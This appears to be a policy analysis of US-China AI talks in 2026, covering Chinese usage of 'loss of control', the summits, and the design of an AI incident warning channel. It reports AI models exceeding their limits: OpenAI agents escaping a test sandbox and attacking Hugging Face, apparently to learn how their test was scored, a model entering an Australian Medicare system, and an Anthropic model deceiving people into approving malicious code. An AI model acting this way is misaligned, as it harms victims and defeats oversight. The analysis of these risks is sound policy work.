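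Framework 2.0 uses *shikong* ("loss of control") for two different dangers. One is AI that competes with humanity for power. The other is "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that extremists might learn from a chatbot how to make them. This second danger is misuse, and it would remain even if AI always obeyed. Counting mentions of *shikong* in Chinese documents would therefore exaggerate how much they discuss AI escaping human control.

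The English translation sometimes obscures a warning. The framework's Chinese text calls for strict prevention of *shikong* (loss of control) risks that threaten human survival and development, but the English version has "uncontrolled risks", which could mean almost any large danger. In a sentence about testing, the English is stronger than the Chinese. The Chinese has developers regularly testing whether a model might escape control, while the English has "will be required to", although the framework is not binding.

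Chinese writing had no established definition of *shikong* (loss of control) for AI, so Tsinghua CISS proposed one. Under its definition, control is lost when a system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or when humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Either condition is enough, so a translation program that keeps making the same mistake would qualify. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a much narrower definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Chinese and American officials could therefore agree to notify each other of every "loss of control" and still disagree about whether most incidents qualify.

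The author, the military-law scholar Li Qiang, also borrows two tests from international law that courts use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it equips the group and helps to organise or plan its operations, but it has "effective control" of a particular act only if it directly ordered that act. If a company told an agent to find weaknesses in the company's own network and the agent attacked a hospital instead, the company would have overall control of the agent but not effective control of the attack. This distinction would help two governments decide whether an incident was accidental or ordered.

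In Munich in February 2025, an American team from Brookings and a Chinese team from Tsinghua each brought 20 terms about AI risk and exchanged definitions for nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings explained that in an earlier round, the teams chose to compare the definitions their governments had published rather than merge them. Comparing them leaves visible the disagreement that a joint definition vague enough for both sides would hide.

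In September 2026, the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the change and attached importance to it, CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported. Researchers use the term for the kind of AI they most fear losing control of, so a reader unfamiliar with the administration's usage could mistake an ordinary sentence about chatbots for a warning about humans losing control.

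### Sincere, strategic or both

Observers explain China's growing attention to loss of control in different ways. Some think its leaders really are worried. Others think China wants to shape global rules and win friends in the developing world, or to slow the country that leads in AI. Chinese commentators are similarly suspicious of Washington. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, says the United States is using the talks to push rules that would hold other countries in "permanent disadvantage".

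The idea that China wants to slow the United States down has the least support in the texts. A government with that aim would presumably ask for limits on large training runs, a pause, or inspections of the most advanced laboratories, all of which would hurt American companies most. In its plans, Beijing asks instead for more open-source software, more data centres and fewer barriers to trade in technology. The equivalent charge, that Washington is using global rules to hold China back, is hard to reconcile with Trump's campaign against such rules. American officials have a more direct tool in export controls, which they can use without mentioning runaway AI.

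It is harder to tell whether China's statements are sincere or a bid for influence, since a government can fear AI and want influence at the same time. One clue is the intended audience. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) argues that a document for foreigners should be read as diplomacy, while one for Chinese officials and companies is more likely to reflect what its drafters think. It concludes that Framework 2.0 is mainly for a domestic audience. The regulator launched it during China's cybersecurity week instead of waiting for the UN General Assembly a week later, and the first version had already led to new Chinese standards. This evidence is not conclusive, because Framework 2.0 also has an official English translation and discusses international cooperation.

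The documents support the view that Beijing is not just performing fear for foreigners, because its warnings are weaker in the texts that foreigners read. The action plan it presented to the world in July 2025 does not mention loss of control, while the technical framework for its own industry does. In July 2026 Xi used the term in his Chinese speech, but the foreign ministry's English account has only the milder phrase about human control. That account is a summary, so the omission may mean little, but it would be odd for a government trying to impress Western scientists.

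Lu observes that Chinese officials treated the safety of the most advanced models as a distant matter while China's own models lagged, and began to stress it as those models approached the frontier. She thinks officials now have more reason to show foreign audiences that China shares their concerns, and leaves open whether the shift is opportunistic. But a government whose own companies are about to build dangerous systems also has more reason to fear them. The timing fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence of whether the officials' concern is sincere.

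The rules Beijing imposes on companies would be better evidence than its statements, because binding rules create real burdens. So far, they suggest that Beijing does not strongly fear losing control of AI. Sheehan and Singer find that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules, and that its leaders still give more weight to development than to risk. AI Safety in China reported that the country's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms, not emerging dangers from frontier models. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release in the past year, according to a Concordia AI count cited in a column reprinted in Jewish World Review. Officials could have demanded the results if they thought one of those models might escape.

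Open-weight models are even harder to reconcile with the sincere reading, because no "one-click control" would reach the copies that people have downloaded. Framework 2.0 acknowledges that such models can spread defects and help criminals, but the only remedy it offers is that assessment of those flaws "should be strengthened". Xi encouraged open source in the same speech that mentioned loss of control, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 at about the same time. Defenders of openness can reply that it also protects people. The head of Hugging Face told the Security Council that when his team tried to use American models against the attack by OpenAI's agents, the models' safeguards blocked the team, which then turned to an open Chinese model.

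Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects Beijing to require more testing before models are released and to set stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. But Arcesati notes that if Beijing limits foreign access to its open models, the motive could be worry about misaligned AI or about leaking know-how. A requirement to test all models for deception or self-replication, including those that stay inside China, would be much clearer evidence of worry about misalignment.

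Some advisers to the Chinese government seem worried about losing control of AI. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, warned that loss of control over AI could set off nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. Its essay, summarised in the newsletter AI Safety in China (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*), argued that only China and the United States could lead the world to a solution. The same newsletter quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who listed loss of control among subjects for cooperation but said that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules written by Washington.

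The Party's interest in control makes it more plausible that its concern about losing control of AI is sincere, but also broadens that concern. Sheehan and Singer describe one of the Party's fears as the risk that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". A ruling party that tolerates no rival organisation has an obvious reason to dislike AI that nobody controls. It would dislike AI controlled by its opponents just as much, a fear Americans have no reason to share.

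Trump plays down the danger of losing control over AI, while his officials test models and propose warnings. His words alone offer no shared fear for the two governments to build on. If the officials' work reflects a fear that he does not voice, the governments may be closer than their speeches suggest, but Beijing has to guess whether it does. Xi, by contrast, has made many public statements about AI. In September, according to Sputnik's Chinese service, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun was asked whether China was moving to the narrower American approach of safety and early warning. He answered that the UN should remain the main channel and that China would also keep talking to the United States, but he did not say which risks it wanted to discuss. Earlier that month, Xiao had complained that Beijing had yet to set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue.

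## The summits and talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart official talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, two years after the Geneva talks. Their negotiators first discussed AI on 20 September, during a round of trade talks in New York. Five days later the White House announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for either government to tell the other about a serious AI incident. Trade negotiators led this work, and the dangers that they and Xi named were mostly hackers, misuse and misunderstandings. The record contains less evidence of fear of losing control of AI, though that fear may have influenced the incident channel.

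### From Beijing to New York

AI was a minor subject at the Beijing summit of 13–15 May. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the discussion of AI and chips "surprisingly muted", given that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had joined the American delegation at the last minute. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* found few trade deals relevant to science and technology. It gave more weight to the less visible start of efforts to build institutions to manage the two countries' mutual vulnerabilities.

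China announced the AI dialogue on 19 May. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said that the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would begin a dialogue about it. He said that the two leading AI powers should promote the technology's development and improve its governance, but he named no risk and gave no date. Washington had issued no similar statement when CSIS published its analysis, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the planned talks that month as a way to keep powerful models from non-state actors. The two governments described their agreement differently, as they had after the Woodside summit in 2023, but this time neither description mentioned loss of control over AI.

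Hacking came up more than most experts had expected at a summit about trade deals. Trump told reporters that he had raised cybersecurity with Xi, and that Xi had talked about American attacks in China. The two presidents were discussing their own governments' hacking of each other, which neither has offered to stop. That may be one reason Bessent spoke of non-state actors, since both governments do want to stop hacking by criminals and terrorists.

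Four months passed before the first session, and the governments said little about their planning. In July, He Lifeng, the vice premier who leads China's trade negotiations, held a video call with Bessent. The Global Times headline was about Chinese concerns over American trade curbs, not AI. In September, China's commerce ministry announced that He Lifeng would visit the United States for trade talks.

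Bessent and Vice Premier He met on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports Bessent's summary. The Chinese commerce ministry called the meeting the eighth round of trade consultations and said the subjects included tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce. It added that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the same arrangement. According to the state broadcaster CCTV, Bessent and He led the AI dialogue themselves, and China will also handle the follow-up through the trade channel.

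In Geneva, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department had met diplomats from China's America department. The Treasury Secretary and vice premier who met in New York had far more authority, which may help explain why an agreement followed within a week. But they were poorly suited to comparing methods for catching a model that deceives its testers.

Xi arrived in Washington three days later. On 24 September, he made his public remark about keeping AI always under human control. In his meeting with Trump the same day, he proposed that the two sides continue the dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. The public remark is broad enough to cover runaway AI, but his proposal to Trump concerns people who abuse the technology.

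The Business Times described that day's remarks as the first time the two leaders had "jointly addressed" warnings that AI could threaten humanity. "Jointly" overstates their agreement, because Trump had posted that morning that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. CBS News reported that the three-day visit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought its new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. AI was one of many items on the White House's list of results, which also included opposition to tolls on international waterways and to an Iranian nuclear weapon, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

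### Two versions of the September agreement

The White House published the American text late on Friday 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet on the whole visit. China's State Council published its text on Saturday. Their passages on AI are nearly identical.

| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
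| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
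| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The State Council kept the ordinary name for the technology, but this doesn't change what the dialogue covers. The dates also differ only slightly, since "by November" would allow a session in October and "in November" would not. Both texts use the word "next" for the exchange, so both governments apparently counted the New York meeting as the first.

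The omission of loss of control matters more. The two governments published almost the same sentences a few hours apart, so their officials probably agreed the wording together. The omission therefore probably reflects what both were willing to publish, rather than how one side chose to summarise the talks. Xi had spoken of human control at the White House the day before, so suitable language was available. The September text is also vaguer than the American account of Woodside, in which the presidents affirmed the need to address "the risks of advanced AI systems". It drops the word "advanced" and mentions benefits alongside the risks.

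The agreement does not require delegations to discuss runaway AI, but one could still raise it under the heading of "risks", much as China's open-ended agenda for Geneva allowed talk about chips.

### Whether the November exchange took place

By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the exchange due in November had happened. The closest to an announcement was Bessent's speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to Sputnik's Chinese service, he said that the United States, on Trump's instructions, had begun work on a new round of AI dialogue with China. Sputnik's headline describes the two countries as launching the round, but the wording in the speech could equally describe preparations. The report gives no date, place or delegation for a session.

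Bessent also said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from risks that might arise from AI and to prevent misunderstandings between them. He said the governments were still setting up the incident channel and should show how two great powers can combine competition with responsible leadership. The "risks" could include AI that escapes control. Misunderstandings between governments are a separate problem that AI under human control could cause just as easily, for instance if one government mistook a criminal's AI-driven attack for an attack by the other.

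Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In Xinhua's English account, Xi's remark on AI follows his comments on drugs, illegal migration and online fraud. He called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks, which suggests he thought the existing contacts were not enough, but he didn't refer to a recent session. According to Xinhua's longer Chinese account, he also told Trump that communication between the two countries' teams must keep up with their leaders. He may have been complaining about slow follow-up in general, or only encouraging the teams to follow up.

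Ng reports that Trump's opening remarks were about the Strait of Hormuz, Iran, the trade balance and American farmers. On AI, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent nevertheless counted the understanding on human involvement in military decisions among the trip's major achievements. If officials also held the promised AI session that month, it is odd that neither Trump nor Xi took such an obvious chance to mention it. Their silence doesn't prove that the session didn't happen, because governments sometimes hold preparatory talks quietly. A delay of a few weeks would also not mean that the dialogue had failed.

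The presidents plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reports that the main tasks left for that meeting are to finalise tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports in each direction and to decide the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. Nobody appears to have announced an AI agreement for Miami. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

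### What brought the two governments back

The presidents agreed in May to hold talks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and public alarm about AI peaked in September, so neither can explain that decision. They could explain how the governments followed up on it, because nobody had yet announced an incident channel in May.

#### Cyberattacks and Mythos

Worry about hacking fits the timing of the talks. ChinaFile suggests that this worry, raised by Anthropic's Mythos model, moved American officials towards them. Trump raised cybersecurity in Beijing, and Bessent said that month that he aimed to keep such models from non-state actors. The worry would also help explain Bessent's role, since a Treasury Secretary is responsible for the stability of the financial system as well as for much of the trade relationship with China.

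The evidence about Mythos comes from the American side, however, and Beijing might have drawn a different lesson from the model. American officials saw Mythos as a preview of what criminals might soon have. Chinese officials could also have seen it as a new weapon for a country that, as Xi reminded Trump, already hacks China. Both sides would have a reason to talk, but the only fear they share is of criminals. Xi's words to Trump about "misuse or malicious use" are the best evidence that Beijing shares that fear.

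#### The July break-in

The attack on Hugging Face is the strongest reason to think that fear of runaway AI affected the talks. About two months after the attack, Bessent proposed that the governments notify each other of AI incidents related to national security. No person had ordered the attack, and one government might need to explain such an event to the other before the other retaliates.

Bessent did not cite the break-in as his reason, and a notice about "national security" incidents would be just as useful after an attack by criminals. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it is still unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. If the governments agree on a definition that covers agents acting without orders, this explanation will look much stronger.

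The heads of two American AI companies made similar proposals. Roytburg reports that on 23 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council that "no nation can manage this alone". He proposed that countries start with small agreements, such as a ban on making biological weapons with AI, then develop ways to verify each other's promises, and finally build a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Their speeches cannot have prompted Bessent's proposal, because he had made it to the Chinese three days earlier. Bessent also left out verification, which Amodei wanted before the alert system.

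#### Public alarm

The alarm in September was much more about losing control of AI. It began when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who lead competing AI companies, then called for stricter regulation of frontier development.

Reports of AI acting on its own added to the concern. According to one, an Anthropic model in a British security test invented identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* describes the two countries' approach to AI as perhaps the most anticipated part of the Washington summit.

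That pressure probably made it awkward for the presidents to finish the summit with nothing on AI, but it did not persuade either government, at least at first, that the danger was real. By September 2026, Trump had called the existential fears a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, and the Chinese leadership and state-backed media had called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to give the United States one. American officials had already encountered this suspicion from the Chinese in 2024.

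Both governments mocked the fear of runaway AI at first, then softened their language before the summit ended. If they had joined the talks because of that fear, they would have had little reason to mock it.

#### Trade diplomacy

Trade negotiations explain who held the AI talks, where and when. The same officials negotiated on tariffs and AI at the same meeting, and they needed results for a series of presidential summits. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng in Shenzhen that both sides might want to pick "something relatively easy" to show more results and build trust, by which he meant farm trade rather than AI or chip controls. But promising to exchange views about AI is also fairly easy, as long as the promise leaves out chips.

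Trade does not explain why the governments chose AI, when they could have filled a communiqué with agreements on goods such as soybeans and coal. They may also have used the trade channel because it was the one that worked. The officials and posts behind the Geneva talks were gone, while Bessent and the vice premier were already in regular contact. So a government afraid of losing control of AI might have used the same two men.

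#### What the agendas and participants support

Judging by the agendas and participants, trade diplomacy and worry about hacking together best explain the talks. Trade diplomacy provided the negotiators and the deadlines, and new hacking tools gave both governments a reason to put AI on the agenda. Concern about runaway AI plausibly contributed to the incident channel but played almost no part in the May decision. The two governments would probably have resumed talks, with much the same participants, even if AI had reliably obeyed its owners.

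American silence about loss of control is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks. The president has called the fear a conspiracy, so his Treasury Secretary is unlikely to give it as the reason for a negotiation, even if he holds it himself. The phrase "serious incidents" would let him cover the subject without naming it. Xi was freer to raise loss of control, and had spoken about it publicly in July, but in September he proposed to Trump that they cooperate against misuse.

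### The case against talking

Some American critics think the talks help China whatever the reason for holding them. Trump's remark about a conspiracy is a blunt version of one argument, that fear of AI will slow the United States down while China catches up. This is a serious objection to a pause or to strict limits on training, but a weak one to the September agreement, which doesn't commit either country to building anything more slowly.

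A better objection is that Beijing will use the talks to seek concessions on chips. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington, and critics already cite earlier negotiations in which they think China won too much. The United States eased some controls on AI chips during the months of de-escalation around the Beijing summit, as DigiChina notes, but moved to tighten them again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. An AI dialogue evidently did not prevent new restrictions. Critics can still reply that a US president who wants four friendly summits in a year has a reason to go easy on China.

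Beijing may also improve its reputation. Xi's line about human control closely echoed what speakers had told the Security Council the day before, and Roytburg argues that this lets China present itself as the responsible power. Trump made that easier by rejecting guardrails on the same day. Washington could reduce Beijing's advantage without giving up much by endorsing human control of AI in general terms, as Bessent later did for military decisions.

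The former American officials in Chow's report answer the critics by saying that Washington can use the talks to learn about China's progress and weaknesses. An American official who learns which failures worry Chinese engineers also learns something about what their models can do. Critics can object that Chinese officials learn from the Americans in the same way, and that the leading country has more to give away. How much either side learns depends on what the delegates know and what their governments let them discuss. Two trade negotiators probably reveal little to each other about frontier models. If engineers and government testers attend later rounds, both the gains the former officials hope for and the leaks the critics fear will become more likely.

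## The channel for warning each other of AI incidents

The incident channel is the part of the September 2026 agreement most likely to matter in an emergency. If an AI system from one country did serious damage in the other, officials could use it to explain what had happened before the other government concluded that it was under attack. By mid-November, the two governments had published almost nothing about how the channel would work.

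### From a proposal to one sentence

Bessent proposed the channel in New York on 20 September, calling it a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. "We want a shared vision of common goals and common threats," he told reporters afterwards, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented the channel as a way to communicate rather than a treaty, and that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks. It also cites a Nikkei report that they had planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

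Beijing did not respond publicly at first. When the two governments announced the channel at the end of Xi's state visit, the announcement no longer included the phrase "national security". The governments may have widened the channel to cover any serious accident, or they may just have agreed on a short sentence and left the details for later.

In November Bessent added that either government should be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. That leaves out a use Ruhl (2024) had suggested in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*. In his example, China needs to reach Washington within minutes because it has learned that an AI system in a third country is gathering money on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure.

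EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. Two outside proposals address most of these questions. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh proposed a design in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, and published a few months before the agreement. After the agreement, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described what the governments might discuss next.

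| Question | The two governments | Elmgren and Koh | Yuyuan Tantian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | Not announced | The State Department with CAISI, the US testing body; China's foreign ministry with its internet regulator | Not discussed |
| What must they report? | "AI incidents"; Bessent adds that they must be serious | Sudden events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response | Models that escape or get out of control; the exact list is open |
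| How fast? | Quickly, according to Bessent | Faster than existing lines allow | By a deadline still to be agreed |
| What follows an alert? | Not announced | Nothing compulsory | Not discussed, but a government that fails to report should face consequences |

### Yuyuan Tantian's agenda

Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in their November AI dialogue?"), wants the governments to begin by grading risks together, which means agreeing on what makes a risk "major" and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a severe loss of control. They would then set rules for which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what happens to a side that does not comply. The account argues that these notices are needed to build up a record of cases, without which nobody can learn how the risks develop. It also wants AI to become part of a wider framework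 of exchanges in which China participates fully and more countries have a voice.

This account is the clearest Chinese description of the channel as protection against AI that escapes human control, a danger that neither government mentioned in its September text. But it is not official policy. According to the account, a person involved in China's negotiations said that time had been very short and that the two sides planned to discuss specifics in November. The account does not attribute the three agenda items to that person. It also includes interviews with a former OpenAI engineer and a California state senator, who suggested that California could start building trust with China while Washington moved slowly.

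American officials would probably resist both the penalties and the wider framework. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi. He responded to the September agreement by writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward" it (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). *AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports crisis channels because they would not constrain American developers, and warns against signing anything enforceable. Elmgren and Koh made their version voluntary, which makes it easier to accept, but a government that kept quiet about a disaster would not have broken any promise.

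The proposals also disagree about what counts as an "incident". Elmgren and Koh exclude problems that develop slowly. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), a proposal for international alerts in general, tests its criteria on ten past cases. In one, OpenAI disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week had shown risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, and the paper would escalate this as a pattern of psychological harm. It would discard another case, in which military AI chose targets, as outside its scope. A channel between Washington and Beijing would need nearly the opposite priorities, because a malfunctioning weapon, unlike a chatbot's effect on its users, could start a war between them.

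### What an alert requires

For a warning to help, a company has to detect the incident and report it to its government, which then has to decide to notify the other government and send a message. The other government has to check the message, and then both have to respond. At each step, someone has a reason to reveal less than they know.

A company can struggle to detect an incident caused by its own AI, even when it wants to know. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had noticed odd behaviour and investigated it. But it learned that its own agents were behind the attack only when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and was told they already had been, because of the attack, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Until then, the victim didn't know who had attacked it, and OpenAI knew something had gone wrong but not whom it had hurt.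 A company also has a motive not to look too closely, because what it finds could end up in court. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

The same fear of liability discourages companies from reporting incidents to their governments, as does the risk that officials will order them to stop using a valuable model. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a legal duty to quickly notify a government agency, which would then coordinate containment if necessary. Nuclear plants, airlines and laboratories that do dangerous biological research already have such duties. Elmgren and Koh find that neither the US nor China has developed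 much of this for AI, although China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Reports from companies would also miss some incidents. *Designing escalation criteria* describes a cluster linked to Russian military intelligence that was discovered through intelligence analysis, journalism and outside audits of chatbots, and that no data from AI companies would have revealed.

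An Australian case shows how long these early steps can take. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia is an American ally and the damage was small, so the delay caused embarrassment rather than a crisis. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, its security staff might have discovered the intrusion during those three months and interpreted it on their own.

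Once a government knows about an incident, it has to decide whether to tell its rival, and the most informative warnings are the riskiest to send. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident attributes much of the activity to an unreleased, highly capable research model. Warning Beijing about that model would have revealed that an American company had an unreleased system able to break out of its test environment and into another company's computers. It would also have revealed that the company's defences had failed, which could interest anyone hoping to steal the model. Chinese officials would face the same problem, and might not want to disclose how far they lagged or how far they had caught up. Admitting responsibility might also lead to demands for compensation.

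Still, a government that expects the victim to trace the attack anyway is better off disclosing it early, because silence would later make it look guilty. The channel would therefore work best for incidents that are hard to hide. A government would be most tempted to stay silent if a model had copied itself to servers abroad but not yet caused damage, which is when an early warning could be most useful.

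A warning can fail if nobody who receives it understands it. Elmgren and Koh want warnings to go directly to technical experts and to contain only facts about the incident, without accusations. A sender might still leave out how the model escaped to protect the company involved, even though that may be what the recipient most needs to know to stop the model.

The recipient must then judge whether the message is true. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes accidental from adversarial incidents and says it is very important to tell them apart at the point of detection, but leaves the method to others. According to EconoTimes, LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack.

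During the response, the victim becomes the one tempted to withhold information. If Chinese engineers described what the agents had reached, they would help the Americans find and shut down the remaining agents, but they would also show a rival which Chinese systems had been easy to enter. The Americans would worry that Beijing might publish their admission or use the technical details in its own attacks.

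### If the agents had attacked a Chinese company

If the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had instead broken into ModelScope, the Chinese company Alibaba's platform for sharing AI models, its engineers would have seen hundreds of intruders working together for days, using other people's credentials and passing on what they had learned. The engineers would have had little reason to suspect runaway software. In the real case too, the public first heard of an unidentified "attacker", a word repeated in the SC Media UK headline *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*.

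If the engineers had traced the intruders to an American company that also works for the Pentagon, Chinese officials might well have called the intrusion an American intelligence operation. They could have ordered a similar attack on an American company. The US government would have regarded that attack as unprovoked because it did not yet know about the first one.

A message through the channel could interrupt this. An American official might write that a company's test had gone wrong, that its agents were inside ModelScope and that nobody had sent them there. The official would list the accounts the agents were using and promise that the company would cut the agents off within the hour. ModelScope's engineers could block those accounts at once, even if nobody in Beijing believed the explanation. If the accounts matched the ones used in the attack and the attack stopped on time, the engineers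 would also know that the sender had correctly identified the attacker.

But that would not show that the attack was an accident. An intelligence agency could also list its own accounts and call off its own operation, especially if it thought the victim was about to expose it. A guilty government would have reason to blame its AI, so the claim alone should not change Beijing's mind much. Suppose Chinese officials initially think an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. They estimate that Washington would send such a message after 90 percent of accidents and, as a cover story, after 60 percent of deliberate attacks. Receiving it should raise their estimate of the chance of an accident from 50 percent to only 60 percent.

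A warning would be more convincing if the sender gave up something valuable to make it. The Americans could explain exactly how the agents got in, including any software flaws nobody else knew about, which an intelligence agency would want to keep for later use. If Washington would reveal this much after 80 percent of accidents but only 10 percent of attacks, the estimated chance that the incident was an accident would rise to almost 90 percent. The sender therefore often has the most reason to withhold the details that would make the warning believable.

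The true story would also sound odd. METR found that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring their test. Chinese intelligence officers would have to believe that about 700 agents had attacked a company to do better on a test. OpenAI had also asked its models to practise hacking, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. It called their actions "unintended", which is true of the escape and the choice of victim, but a suspicious reader in Beijing would notice that the hacking itself was intended.

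The choice of victim might help the Americans, because an attack on a platform that hosts models and test data fits the explanation that the agents were looking for information about a test. An attack on a naval base would not. The agents' records would be better evidence, but someone has to read them. Two METR employees and a contractor from another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI to produce their account, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), and METR published it on 26 August, weeks after the attack. Beijing would have wanted an answer sooner and would hardly have accepted the word of an American organisation. OpenAI would have been unlikely to let Chinese officials read the records of its most advanced unreleased model. The governments could agree in advance on investigators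 they both trust, but nothing they have published suggests that they have discussed this.

### How earlier crisis lines fared

The United States and China have two publicly known crisis lines: a hotline between their capitals, dating from 1998, and the Defense Telephone Link between their armed forces, dating from 2008. The table draws on Ruhl and on Elmgren and Koh.

| Year | Event | What happened on the line |
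|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Calls on the hotline went unanswered |
| 2001 | An American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island | Calls on the hotline went unanswered |
| 2020 | Chinese officers feared a surprise American attack | The top US general reportedly used the defence line to reassure his counterpart |
| 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan | China left the defence line dormant and cancelled several military dialogues |
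| 2023 | A Chinese balloon crossed the United States | China left the defence line dormant |

The Belgrade bombing is the closest precedent for an AI accident. It killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had hit the wrong building because of faulty targeting information, but China did not accept the explanation. In 2023, China said a civilian weather balloon had blown off course, and the United States called it a spy balloon and shot it down. Answering the telephone might have reduced tensions in both cases, but it would not have settled whether the event was an accident.

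The 2001 collision killed the Chinese pilot, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. Both governments had strong reasons to talk, but each publicly blamed the other, and a Chinese official who took a friendly call too soon could have looked weak. In 2020 there had been no incident to apologise for, and the American general was offering reassurance that his counterpart could hear without political risk. This suggests that an AI channel would be more useful for clearing up a suspicion than for talking after an American model had visibly hurt Chinese people.

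Ruhl cautions that governments keep most crisis communication secret, so hotlines may have worked in cases the public has never heard of. Nobody can know how past crises would have gone without them, either. He still thinks China's record of ignoring hotline calls is a serious obstacle, and he wants both countries to get used to answering.

Elmgren and Koh try to account for this record in their design. They would house the channel in civilian agencies, because Beijing has tended to cut off military contacts first when it is angry, and would use it for routine exchanges so that the staff on both sides know each other before a crisis. The defence line requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, by which time an attack like the one on Hugging Face could be well under way. Americans often worry that China will demand concessions for taking part, but Elmgren and Koh answer that neither side can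 use the channel as leverage if both think they need it about equally.

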